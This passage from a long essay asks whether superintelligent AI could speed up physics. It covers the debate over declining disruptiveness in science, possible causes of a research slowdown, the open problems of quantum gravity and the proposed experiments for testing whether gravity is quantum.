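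Hindsight may have helped the older discoveries, since the importance of quantum mechanics has had most of a century to become clear. But hindsight should also have helped old discoveries in chemistry and medicine, so the contrast with those fields suggests that something particular to physics caused the decline.

The survey stopped at the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize when it was conducted, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen thought this shortage was a bad sign. Clancy considers the possibility that the Nobel committee instead has a long queue of older work to honour before the discoverers die. Some later discoveries have since won, including the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star, which was honoured in 2019.

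### The dispute over disruptive papers

Citations give a much larger sample than prizes. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become steadily less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They had studied about 45 million papers. A paper is disruptive in this sense if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. To score a paper, Park's team looked at what others published in the following five years and counted three numbers:

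- **F**, the papers that cite it but none of its references
- **B**, the papers that cite both it and at least one of its references
- **R**, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), and its maximum is 1. A paper with F = 8, B = 1 and R = 1 scores 0.7.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a bug in plotting software had hidden almost a million papers with a score of exactly 1. In a similar database, they found that 97% of the papers with this score had no recorded references. Without references, B and R must be zero, so a paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. They looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. They concluded that the average score had fallen because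 record-keeping had improved. When they left out every paper with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared, as it did in a separate set of 461,359 papers from the American Physical Society.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) replies that Holst's database contained many items that are not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books, which were published without references. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team had looked up, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had the correct references for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues repeated the analysis on Holst's preferred data, excluding papers without references, average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, and it fell in every field. They add that other researchers have found declines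 without using citations.

The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline. But the decline is hard to interpret for physics, because the score does not measure the importance of a discovery. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) argues that the score mainly reflects whether a paper displaces the most influential work it cites. The papers that announced the Higgs boson, for example, were unlikely to displace the theory they confirmed. If the existing theories of physics are right, physicists can make important discoveries for decades without their papers scoring as disruptive.

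Clancy reviews several other signs of a slowdown. For example, the number of distinct topics in the titles of scientific papers stopped growing some time after the 1970s. Clancy concludes that discoveries of a given size have become harder to make, but rejects the idea that scientists are about to run out of them.

### What could cause a slowdown?

A shortage of easy discoveries is only one possible cause of a slowdown in physics. Researchers may also need longer to learn what others have already discovered, they may lack new data, or universities and funders may reward the wrong work. A superintelligence would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

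In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones argued that researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge", because each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn unless it makes older knowledge obsolete. Researchers therefore start later, or specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Bloom and colleagues report that Jones found inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and research teams were growing. Team size is weaker evidence in physics. Ernest Rutherford was the only author of the 1911 paper that announced the atomic nucleus, but modern experiments need large teams for their detectors, however much each member knows.

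AI should help more with the burden of knowledge than with any other cause of slower discovery, since the best models already know much of the literature in many specialities. If this burden is the main problem, physicists must have overlooked many results that a better-read researcher could find, and AI should now be finding them. There are early signs that it is. Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived and proved that certain scattering amplitudes for gluons, which physicists had long assumed to be zero, are not zero under special conditions. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed had been curious about the problem for fifteen years. But we can infer little from one such result about how many others remain to be found or how important they are.

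A lack of new data, the empirical bottleneck, can look much like depletion, because in both cases physicists work harder and find less. A better instrument should reveal the difference, since it will probably find little if few important discoveries remain but may find a lot if data are the problem. Recent experience in fundamental physics is mixed. The LHC has found no unexpected particles, but in the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, which argues that physics has become a victim of its own success, calls that discovery by far the most thrilling scientific revelation of recent decades. If the problem is a shortage of data, AI could relieve it only indirectly.

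Works in Progress puts more blame on incentives. Academics gain status by publishing in leading journals and collecting citations, which encourages them to work within the frameworks of senior colleagues. When eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, newcomers enter their fields and produce an unusually large share of the influential work. Some studies also suggest that scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants.

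AI can write grant applications, but if every applicant uses it, the competition may simply become more demanding. A superintelligence would not need tenure and could spend years on an unfashionable problem, but whoever paid for the computing might prefer a famous problem or a quick result. AI could therefore do a lot to counter poor incentives only if the people in charge of it had better incentives.

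Of the possible causes of slower progress in physics, AI would help least with a shortage of easy discoveries. A faster researcher would use up the remaining easy discoveries sooner, and after that it would have an advantage only if it could reach results that people could not.

### The laws behind everyday life

Physicists may have nothing left to discover in one part of physics, the basic laws behind everyday life. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued since at least 2010 that people completely know these laws (*The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, 2010). He means the particles, forces and basic rules that account for things like tables, chemical elements and nerve signals. He does not mean that physicists understand everything those laws imply.

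The full argument is in Carroll (2021), *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. It concerns the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning it is accurate up to some energy and summarises unknown physics above that energy in a few measurable numbers.

The Core Theory has an advantage over older theories because it is an effective field theory, which specifies where it should work, mainly in terms of energy. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for very strong gravity (as it does), for very weak gravity, or for objects moving in a particular direction. Experimenters have tested the Core Theory across all the energies that matter in everyday life.

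It could still be wrong there if the known particles behave differently from what it predicts, but a large enough difference would violate principles that experimenters have tested very accurately, such as relativity and quantum mechanics. It could also be wrong if there are unknown particles or forces. Carroll answers this with "crossing symmetry", which connects different processes that involve the same particles. Roughly, if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, an electron and its antiparticle can collide and create the unknown particle. Colliders would therefore have produced any particle light enough and strongly interacting enough to affect everyday objects. Any undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to affect them.

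One objection is that people have believed similar things before. Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have said the same. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics transformed physics.

Carroll replies, persuasively, that a hundred years ago physicists could not answer simple questions about ordinary things, such as why there are different elements or what keeps a table from collapsing, and now they can. Earlier theories also lacked the built-in limits of an effective field theory. Carroll does not offer this as a proof. The argument would fail if one of its basic principles broke down in ordinary conditions, but there is no sign that any of them does.

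If Carroll is right, physicists already know all the laws that affect everyday life, so a superintelligence will not find a new force that makes better batteries possible. It might still find a better battery, because physicists have not worked out all the consequences of the known laws. Carroll says that they do not understand high-temperature superconductivity, for example, even though nobody expects it to require new particles or forces. His argument also leaves open dark matter, the early universe, the interiors of black holes and quantum gravity, where there may be deeper laws to discover.

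### Do scientists who use AI crowd together?

How long the stock of easy discoveries lasts also depends on what researchers choose to study. A new framework like Maxwell's can lead to many further discoveries, while a slightly more accurate prediction may lead to none. If AI draws researchers towards safe problems with plenty of data, it may lower r even as it increases their capacity.

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics and five other natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers that used AI. Experts labelled a sample by hand, and their labels mostly matched the model's.

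Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects more than a year earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew samples of papers and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same piece of AI research cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many researchers were following the same popular work without building on one another's.

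Looking for the reason, Hao and colleagues found that topics with more available data attracted more AI research, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. They warn that AI may draw scientists away from questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce. Djajadikerta sees the study as an early sign of "hypernormal science", in which researchers become ever better at making predictions within existing theories and worse at asking new kinds of question.

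The evidence for this is still fairly weak. The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the difference was small, at less than 5%. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI papers used older techniques, such as image classification, that need a large dataset to learn from. A language model can work on a problem in quantum field theory without such a dataset, and the study has only preliminary results for language models.

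AI can also spread researchers across more topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold increased basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold had made these neglected proteins easier to study, so more biologists studied them.

Physicists could benefit in the same way wherever they have many measured examples, as they do for materials. Fundamental physics has much less data to learn from. *AI in Science*, a working paper on how AI changes research, contrasts "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics", where few observations conflict with the accepted theories. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, but nobody has yet measured a quantum effect of gravity that an AI could learn from.

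## What is unresolved between general relativity and quantum mechanics?

General relativity and quantum mechanics work well together at every energy that experimenters have reached. Physicists can calculate several quantum effects of gravity, although nobody has measured one. In *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory*, Donoghue (2022) describes the claim that the two theories are incompatible, which is common in popular accounts, as "wrong, or at least misleadingly simplistic". But the combination fails near the Planck scale and inside black holes, and physicists do not know what time would mean in a fully quantum universe.

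### How the two theories work together

Physicists combine the theories by treating general relativity as an effective field theory, like the rest of the Core Theory. *Reimagining Gravity* (2026) compares this with Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. In the 1930s Fermi described the particles involved as if they all met at a single point, although a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the force between them. Fermi's theory is accurate at energies well below the W boson's mass, and physicists used it for decades before anyone found the W boson.

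For gravity, theorists start with a smooth spacetime, usually a flat one, and treat small ripples in it as a quantum field. The smallest possible ripples are gravitons, which would carry gravity as photons carry light. Theorists then write down every term that the symmetries of general relativity allow, starting with the simplest:

−Λ + R / (16πG) + c₁R² + …

Here R measures the curvature of spacetime, G is the strength of gravity and Λ is the cosmological constant. The terms with Λ and R give Einstein's theory. The others contain higher powers of the curvature, and their constants (c₁ and so on) represent the effects of whatever unknown physics exists at very high energies. Donoghue estimates that the constants of the curvature-squared terms, which theorists would normally expect to be around 1, would have to exceed about 10^65 to affect gravity noticeably at a distance of a millimetre.

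Some predictions do not depend on these constants. Unknown physics at high energies directly affects gravity only over very short distances, but gravitons have no mass and can travel any distance. Theorists can therefore calculate the long-range quantum effects from what they already know.

### The quantum correction to Newton's law

The best-known result is a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses, M and m, at a distance r from each other:

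V(r) = −(GMm / r) × [1 + 3G(M + m) / (c²r) + (41 / 10π) × Għ / (c³r²)]

The 1 in the brackets gives Newton's law. The next term comes from relativity alone, and the last is the quantum correction, which contains Planck's constant ħ. Several groups published different values for its coefficient before *Quantum Gravitational Corrections to the Nonrelativistic Scattering Potential of Two Masses* (Bjerrum-Bohr, Donoghue and Holstein, 2003) obtained 41/10π, or about 1.3. Mistakes were easy to make because large contributions nearly cancel. Before dividing by π, the different types of graviton exchange contribute −15.7, +28, −22, +7 and −1.4, which add up to −4.1. Dividing by π gives −1.3, and the minus sign is the one at the front of the formula. Theorists have since confirmed the answer by two other methods.

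The figure of 41/10π applies to the energy. Newton's law is usually written for the force, which depends on how fast the energy changes with distance, so the quantum term in the force is three times larger, at 123/10π or about 3.9.

| Distance | Quantum correction to the energy, as a fraction of Newton's value | Quantum correction to the force, as a fraction of Newton's value |
|---|---|---|
| One metre | 3.4 × 10^-70 | 1.0 × 10^-69 |
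| Width of a proton (1.7 × 10^-15 m) | 1.2 × 10^-40 | 3.5 × 10^-40 |
| Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 m) | 1.3 | 3.9 |

At the Planck length the "correction" is larger than the force it corrects, so the formula no longer works there.

The coefficient also depends on the situation. It is 41/(10π), or about 1.31, for two particles that scatter off each other. For two objects that stay still, *Constraining Regular Black Hole Models with the Effective Field Theory treatment* (Viollet, 2026) gives 17/(20π), or about 0.27. Including photons raises 1.31 to about 1.39, by the formula in *Quantum gravitational corrections for spinning particles* (2016). With any of these values, the effect is still far too small for experimenters to detect.

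The calculation is still useful because any quantum theory that reduces to general relativity at low energies has to give the same answer. Viollet used the result for stationary objects to check the Hayward metric, a popular description of a black hole without a singularity, and found that the metric does not match.

### An endless list of constants

The effective theory stops making useful predictions at high enough energies. Physicists calculate with a series of corrections called loops, and Claude's amplitude calculation went to nine loops. With gravity, the loops produce infinities. Theorists can remove these by adjusting the theory's constants, but each extra loop requires terms with a higher power of the curvature, and each new term has a new constant that physicists must measure.

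In 1974, Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman found that this problem appears at one loop if the theory includes matter. In 1986, Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti showed that it appears at two loops even without matter. The Standard Model doesn't have this problem, because the same couple of dozen constants are enough however many loops physicists calculate.

At low energies, physicists can ignore almost all of the endless list of terms. Each term contributes less than the one before it, by a factor of roughly (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of the process and E_P is the Planck energy. For a collision at the LHC, this factor is about 10^-30. At the Planck energy the factor is 1, so every term matters and physicists would need infinitely many measurements before they could predict anything.

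Eichhorn (2026), in *Asymptotically safe quantum gravity and its phenomenology*, describes a closely related problem, which is that gravity becomes stronger at higher energies. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the two can turn into a pair of muons (heavier relatives of the electron). To a first approximation, the probability of this is proportional to

4πα² / (3s) + πG²s / 20

where s is the square of the collision energy and α, about 1/137, is the strength of electromagnetism. The first term comes from exchanging a photon and shrinks as the energy rises. The second comes from exchanging a graviton and grows. At the energy of an LHC collision, the graviton term would be about 10^-57 of the photon term. They become equal at about a fifth of the Planck energy, and beyond that the graviton term keeps growing, faster than the usual limits on quantum scattering allow. Eichhorn notes that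 these limits may not strictly apply to gravity, but a theory that works at all energies would be expected to stop the growth somehow.

Fermi's theory had similar problems, and adding the W boson solved them. The theory of gravity may also need an ingredient that nobody has found. Or it may already have the right ingredients, but they interact so strongly at the Planck scale that calculating with a series of small corrections doesn't work.

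### Singularities and lost information

General relativity fails inside black holes even without quantum mechanics. According to its equations, matter that falls into a black hole soon reaches a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. The curvature also becomes infinite if physicists run the equations back to the beginning of the universe. An infinite answer usually means that physicists have used a theory outside its range. The effective theory cannot replace general relativity near a singularity, because it relies on higher powers of the curvature being less important, and there they become more important. A complete theory would have to explain what happens instead.

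The black hole information problem is more surprising, because it arises where the effective theory ought to work. Hawking's calculation implies that a black hole's radiation depends on properties such as its mass, but not on what fell in. Two black holes of the same mass, one formed from hydrogen and the other from iron, would give off the same radiation, and after both had evaporated nothing would show which was which. But in quantum mechanics two different starting states can never end up the same, so anyone who knew the final state exactly could in principle work out the starting state.

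The information might escape in the radiation, stay in a small remnant of the black hole, or disappear completely. If it disappears, quantum mechanics has to change. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) point out in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* that a remnant would conflict with the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold.

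A large black hole has very little curvature at its horizon, so Hawking's calculation seems reliable there. If the information does escape, something must be wrong with a method that physicists trust in ordinary conditions. Simplified models, such as the one in the Page time problem that Astra and Opus 5.5 solved, suggest that the information does escape, but physicists still don't know how this happens in a real black hole.

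### The problem of time

In ordinary quantum mechanics, time is a clock outside the system. The Schrödinger equation describes how the quantum state Ψ changes as the clock runs:

iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

General relativity has no outside clock, because time is part of the geometry that matter bends. When physicists apply the standard rules of quantum mechanics to the whole of spacetime, they get HΨ = 0, where Ψ is the quantum state and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the total energy. In the Schrödinger equation, the state's rate of change is proportional to HΨ, so the state never changes.

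We see things change, so physicists have to find time somewhere inside the theory. One approach is to use one part of the universe as a clock for the rest. Another is to solve the troublesome equations first and apply quantum mechanics to what remains. A paper written with the help of GPT-6 Astra took this second approach in November 2026. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied that there is more than one way to carry it out, and that different ways will almost certainly lead to different quantum theories (Oppenheim 2026, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*).

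The effective theory avoids the problem by using the time of the smooth spacetime it starts from, but a trace of the problem remains. Donoghue explains that quantum corrections bend the paths of photons and other massless particles by slightly different amounts. Physicists normally use the path of light to mark the boundary between events that can influence each other and events that can't, so these differences slightly blur the boundary. The blurring is negligible in ordinary conditions but grows as the effective theory approaches its limits.

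### Two related puzzles

The cosmological constant problem is separate from the conflict between the theories, though people often confuse the two. Quantum theory implies that empty space has energy, and that each kind of particle contributes an amount that grows with the fourth power of its mass. The electron's contribution alone should be more than 10^30 times the total that astronomers infer from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Physicists can get the right total by choosing a value of the cosmological constant, Λ, that cancels almost all of this energy. The theories therefore don't contradict each other here, but nobody knows why the cancellation should be so exact.

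A theory of quantum gravity may or may not explain why Λ is so much smaller than physicists expected. *Massive Gravity @ 15* (2026) treats quantum gravity and the size of Λ as separate problems, and looks for the answer to the second in how gravity behaves over very large distances instead of at the Planck scale. The puzzle still gives physicists a reason to be cautious about the effective theory. Donoghue warns that, having been wrong about Λ, they may be wrong about the size of the other constants too.

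Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result of a measurement, but physicists disagree about how a single result comes about. This is called the measurement problem. It arises even with one atom in a laboratory, where gravity makes no practical difference, so a theory of quantum gravity might not solve it. However, Roger Penrose and others have suggested that the laws of quantum mechanics change for large objects, and that gravity is involved. A quantum theory of the whole universe also makes the problem harder to ignore, because nobody is outside the universe to measure it.

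### String theory

Physicists have proposed many theories of quantum gravity. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) observes that after more than fifty years none has a clear lead, largely because there are no decisive experiments. Three of the best known are string theory, loop quantum gravity and asymptotic safety, and they start from very different assumptions.

String theory assumes that the basic objects in nature are tiny strings, not points. Each way a string can vibrate looks like a different particle. *At the Corner of Quantum and Gravity* (2026) recounts that theorists first used strings to describe the strong force, then realised that one vibration has the properties of a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. Gravity is therefore built into the theory. Einstein's equations also follow from it, because strings can move consistently only through a spacetime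 that at least approximately obeys them. For certain idealised black holes, string theorists have counted the possible internal states and found the entropy that Hawking's work implies.

String theory works only in ten dimensions, or 26 in its simplest version, according to *Selected topics in string field theory* (2025). To describe our universe, string theorists have to hide the extra dimensions. There are an enormous number of ways to do this, each leading to different particles and forces, and nobody has identified the one that matches our universe. Some theorists instead look for low-energy theories that no consistent theory of quantum gravity could produce, but so far their rules for recognising such theories are mostly conjectures.

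String theorists also lack an agreed definition of the theory that would cover a universe like ours. Their best definition, the AdS/CFT correspondence, applies to spacetimes with a different overall curvature. Pius's *Quantum Gravity in Asymptotically Flat Spacetimes from Unstable D-Branes* (October 2026) proposed a counterpart for spacetime that is flat at large distances and used it to recover the usual series of corrections for colliding strings.

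### Loop quantum gravity

Loop quantum gravity applies the rules of quantum mechanics directly to the geometry of spacetime, so in this theory areas and volumes come in smallest possible units, much as light comes in photons. It does not start from a smooth background and is not meant to unify gravity with the other forces.

The main difficulty for loop quantum gravity is to get ordinary spacetime back. *Nonlocal correlations for semiclassical states in loop quantum gravity* (2025) reports that physicists have done this for simple models of the universe, and that the theory correctly describes how gravitons travel over long distances. They have not done it for spacetimes in general. They also lack a full description of the states that satisfy HΨ = 0, which the paper calls the main missing step in the original version of the theory.

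This makes loop quantum gravity hard to compare with known physics. Viollet notes that the black hole models it has inspired involve choices that the theory does not determine and that affect what happens even at low energies. The quantum correction to Newton's law could help rule out some of these choices.

### Asymptotic safety

Asymptotic safety is the most conservative of the three approaches. It assumes that gravity is an ordinary quantum field theory at all energies, and that the theory does have infinitely many constants, but that they are related to one another.

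To find the relations, physicists include quantum fluctuations at shorter and shorter distances and calculate how the constants change. In most versions of the theory, some of the constants would grow without limit. But there may be a "fixed point", a set of values at which the constants stop changing. Only a small family of theories would reach it, so measuring a few constants would determine the rest. Physicists could then make predictions at the Planck scale.

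Eichhorn, who works on this approach, considers the fixed point "established beyond reasonable doubt" for gravity without matter in Euclidean spacetime, a mathematical simplification in which time behaves like a fourth dimension of space. The evidence is agreement among many approximate calculations rather than a proof. Calculations that include the particles of the Standard Model are also promising.

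Calculations with real time are harder. A black hole's horizon depends on the difference between past and future, so it has no Euclidean counterpart, and physicists cannot simply translate their Euclidean results into real time. Eichhorn describes the first calculations with real time as grounds for optimism, but they rely on simple approximations or cover only some kinds of spacetime. Researchers have only recently begun to focus on whether the fixed point would stop the runaway growth in collisions like the one that produces muons. Donoghue warns that some researchers have treated G as if it changed with the energy of a real collision, when the change is only a step in the calculation.

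### Are the approaches converging?

If these approaches were different views of one theory, a superintelligence might only have to combine them. Eichhorn hopes that connections between them will reveal features that any theory of quantum gravity must have. There are some signs of such connections. *Asymptotic Safety and Canonical Quantum Gravity* (2025) compares asymptotic safety with the family of approaches that includes loop quantum gravity. The two developed largely separately. Researchers have also proposed using methods from loop quantum gravity to study asymptotic safety with real time.

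*Time and causality in quantum gravity* argues the opposite, that fifty years of work have mostly driven the approaches further apart. It compares the approaches to the theories of matter in Newton's day, when alchemists, followers of Aristotle and believers in tiny particles held ideas that could not all be combined. This view currently looks closer to the truth, since the approaches share some methods but have not led to the same new predictions.

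### What physicists believe

Surveys also show how little agreement there is. In August 2024, Chen and colleagues surveyed a black hole conference in Copenhagen, and 85 of the 151 registered participants replied. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to a larger survey, conducted in the summer of 2025 through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Both surveys asked for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity.

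| Answer | Copenhagen (78 answers) | *Physics Magazine* (1,664 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 21% | 19% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 13% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5% |
| Other named approaches | 5% | 5% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 18% |
| Something else | 27% | 12% |
| No opinion | 24% | 29% |

String theory was the most popular named theory in both surveys, but only about a fifth of respondents chose it. The high share with no opinion in the larger survey partly reflects who took part, since only 12 of these people were gravity researchers.

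More physicists than readers might expect think that gravity is not quantum. Oppenheim, for example, is developing a theory in which gravity is classical. Donoghue argues that gravity cannot be classical if quantum theory works as physicists now understand it.

Respondents were also divided about black holes. In Copenhagen, 53% thought a black hole preserves information and 22% thought information is lost. In the larger survey, the figures were 54% and 19%. Only 29% in Copenhagen and 41% in the larger survey said matter inside a black hole ends up crushed into a singularity.

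Neither survey used a random sample. The Copenhagen one was also very small, and asymptotic safety beat loop quantum gravity in it by six votes to five. But the two surveys polled quite different groups and neither found a majority for any theory, so physicists probably do not have a favourite that only needs finishing.

### How useful would a solution be?

Physicists can predict the results of nearly every experiment without a theory of quantum gravity, because the effects they leave out are so small. In a hydrogen atom, the gravitational attraction between the proton and the electron is about 10^39 times weaker than the electrical attraction. The quantum correction to that gravitational attraction is about 10^48 times smaller still, far too small to ever matter in chemistry or engineering.

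Even if a deeper theory explained the masses of the known particles, engineers could keep using the measured values. This supports 4gravitons's doubt that such a theory would soon lead to new technology. A superintelligence could therefore solve quantum gravity without speeding up most of physics.

The conclusion could be wrong if quantum gravity has larger effects than the effective theory suggests. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, 10% of respondents thought such effects explain what astronomers attribute to dark matter, and 13% thought they cause the accelerating expansion of the universe. If either group is right, quantum gravity is already affecting what astronomers see.

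Work on the problem can also be useful before anyone solves it. Theorists developed ways to calculate how gravitons scatter, and found that the same calculations also contain ordinary, non-quantum gravity. According to Donoghue, these methods have grown into their own field, and physicists use them to predict the gravitational waves from pairs of orbiting black holes. Detectors have recorded such waves since 2015.

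## Can any experiment test quantum gravity?

No foreseeable experiment can reach the Planck scale, where the rival theories of quantum gravity should differ most. Physicists may be able to answer the easier question of whether gravity obeys quantum mechanics at all. *The elusive signatures of quantum gravity* (Aspelmeyer and Carney, 2026) says a direct test may be plausible within the next two decades.

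### A collider 2,500 light-years around

Particle physicists study very short distances by colliding particles at very high energies. Engineers designed the LHC, which is 26.7 kilometres around, for collisions of 14,000 GeV. With the same magnets, the energy a ring can reach is proportional to its circumference, so a ring that reached the Planck energy of 1.22 × 10^19 GeV would measure

26.7 km × (1.22 × 10^19 / 14,000) ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 km ≈ 2,500 light-years

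This assumes that two beams of protons meet head-on, each with half the energy, and that all of a proton's energy goes into the collision. But the quarks and gluons inside the proton share its energy, so the ring would have to be several times larger.

The calculation also leaves out the radiation that charged particles give off when they turn. This loss is small at the LHC, but a proton at the Planck energy would radiate away almost all its energy within a tiny fraction of the first lap. A working ring would need weaker magnets and a far greater circumference.

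The size depends a lot on the design. Magnets twice as strong would halve the ring's size, if radiation were not a problem. A straight accelerator avoids the turns, but at 0.1 GeV per metre, about the most that conventional technology has achieved, it would be 13,000 light-years long. Using waves in a plasma, physicists have given electrons about a thousand times as much energy per metre, but only over very short distances. An accelerator that could sustain that rate along its whole length would need to be 13 light-years long.

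Even then, the particles would have to pass within roughly a Planck length of each other for quantum gravity to affect them strongly. With beams as intense as the LHC's, that would happen about once in 10^24 years.

Gravity might become strong at a much lower energy if space has large enough extra dimensions. Experimenters have looked for signs of this in collisions at the LHC and in the force between objects a fraction of a millimetre apart, and have found none.

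### Could anyone detect a single graviton?

Physicists could also look for gravitons, which the effective theory of gravity predicts at any energy. In a 2012 lecture, *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that detecting a single one may be impossible. By Dyson's estimate, the weakest gravitational wave that the LIGO observatory could detect contains about 3 × 10^37 gravitons. To detect one graviton, LIGO would have to measure the distance between its mirrors to within a Planck length. Quantum uncertainty would make the mirrors jitter too much for this unless they were so heavy that they would collapse into a black hole.

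Dyson also considered waiting for an atom to absorb a graviton and eject an electron. The Sun emits gravitons because its hot particles collide. If the whole Earth were a perfect detector, it would catch about four of them in five billion years. Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn noted in 2006 that neutrinos would set off such a detector far more often than gravitons, and that a shield thick enough to stop the neutrinos would collapse into a black hole.

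*Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing* (Tobar et al., 2024) describes a way around part of this argument. A strong gravitational wave, such as one from two merging neutron stars, contains so many gravitons that a detector could absorb one even though each is extremely unlikely to interact. The detector would be a metal bar cooled until it vibrates as little as quantum mechanics allows. Its vibrations can gain energy only in fixed steps, each equal to the energy of one graviton at the bar's natural frequency. Physicists would watch for a single step when LIGO recorded a wave. For a bar of the right mass, the chance of exactly one step is about 37%.

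Such a signal would be a great achievement, but it would not prove that gravitational waves consist of gravitons. When light falls on a metal, it knocks out electrons one at a time, which Einstein took as evidence for photons. Aspelmeyer and Carney explain that physicists later accounted for the effect using a classical wave of light and quantum electrons. The bar is a quantum object too, so a classical gravitational wave could also make it gain energy in single steps. One serious objection is that energy would then not be conserved in each separate event, but experimenters could not check this because the wave would lose far too little energy to measure.

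Physicists settled the matter for light in the 1970s and 1980s with more demanding experiments. A half-silvered mirror splits a classical wave between two detectors, but a single photon registers in only one of them. A similar experiment for gravity would need a way to split a gravitational wave and detectors that catch most of the gravitons. A detector like LIGO effectively absorbs about one graviton in 10^30. Aspelmeyer and Carney say that with so few absorbed, the signals would look exactly like the random clicks a classical wave produces.

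### Two falling diamonds

Physicists can test the ordinary gravitational pull between two small objects instead of looking for gravitons in gravitational waves. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a state that combines several positions. If gravity is quantum, the gravitational field of such an object should also be in a superposition.

To test whether the gravitational field is quantum, an experiment has to put the source of the gravity in superposition. Watching how a quantum object falls is not enough. In 1975 experimenters put neutrons in a superposition of two heights and measured the effect of gravity on them, but the Earth's field could still have been classical. Oxford University's *Scientists observe Einstein’s gravity in the quantum world* (2026) reports the first observation of another long-predicted effect of gravity on a falling quantum object.

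In 1957, Richard Feynman suggested an experiment to test quantum gravity. Sixty years later, two groups independently turned the idea into practical proposals. Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues published *A Spin Entanglement Witness for Quantum Gravity* (2017), and Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral published *Gravitationally-induced entanglement between two massive particles is sufficient evidence of quantum effects* (2017). Both proposals involve entanglement, in which two objects share a quantum state that can't be described as a separate state for each object.

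In Bose's version, experimenters release two tiny diamonds side by side, 450 micrometres apart. Each has a radius of about 1 micrometre, a mass of about 10^-14 kg and an impurity whose electron acts as a small magnet, or spin. The experiment has four steps:

1. Put each spin in a superposition of up and down. A very uneven magnetic field then pushes the two parts of the superposition in opposite directions, and after half a second each diamond is in two places 250 micrometres apart.
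2. Let the diamonds fall freely side by side for about 2.5 seconds, with gravity as the only significant force between them.
3. Bring the two parts of each diamond back together, which takes another half second.
4. Measure the spins, and repeat many times to see whether they are more strongly correlated than two separate objects could be.

While the diamonds fall, gravity shifts the phase of the quantum state (where it is in its cycle) by an amount that depends on how far apart they are:

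φ = Gm²t / (ħr)

Here m is the mass of each diamond, t is the time and r is the distance between the diamonds. Each diamond has two possible places, so there are four combinations.

| Combination | Distance | Phase after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the inner side | 200 micrometres | 0.79 |
| Both on the left | 450 micrometres | 0.35 |
| Both on the right | 450 micrometres | 0.35 |
| Both on the outer side | 700 micrometres | 0.23 |

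If each diamond simply picked up a phase of its own, the inner and outer phases would add up to the same total as the left and right ones. They add up to 1.02 and 0.70, and the difference means that the diamonds are entangled. (Bose and colleagues estimate a difference of about 0.5.)

The distances are a compromise, because moving the diamonds closer together would strengthen the gravity between them but also a weak electrical attraction, which at 200 micrometres is already a tenth as strong as gravity. The diamonds also have to avoid almost every stray gas molecule, because a collision would reveal where they are and destroy the superposition. This requires a pressure of about 10^-15 pascals, some 10^20 times lower than atmospheric pressure, and diamonds cooled to 0.15 degrees above absolute zero. They would drop about 60 metres in 3.5 seconds of free fall.

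### How far have laboratories got?

Nobody has come close to doing the experiment. Physicists can make small superpositions of heavy objects or large superpositions of light ones, but the test needs a large superposition of a heavy object. Aspelmeyer and Carney give several examples.

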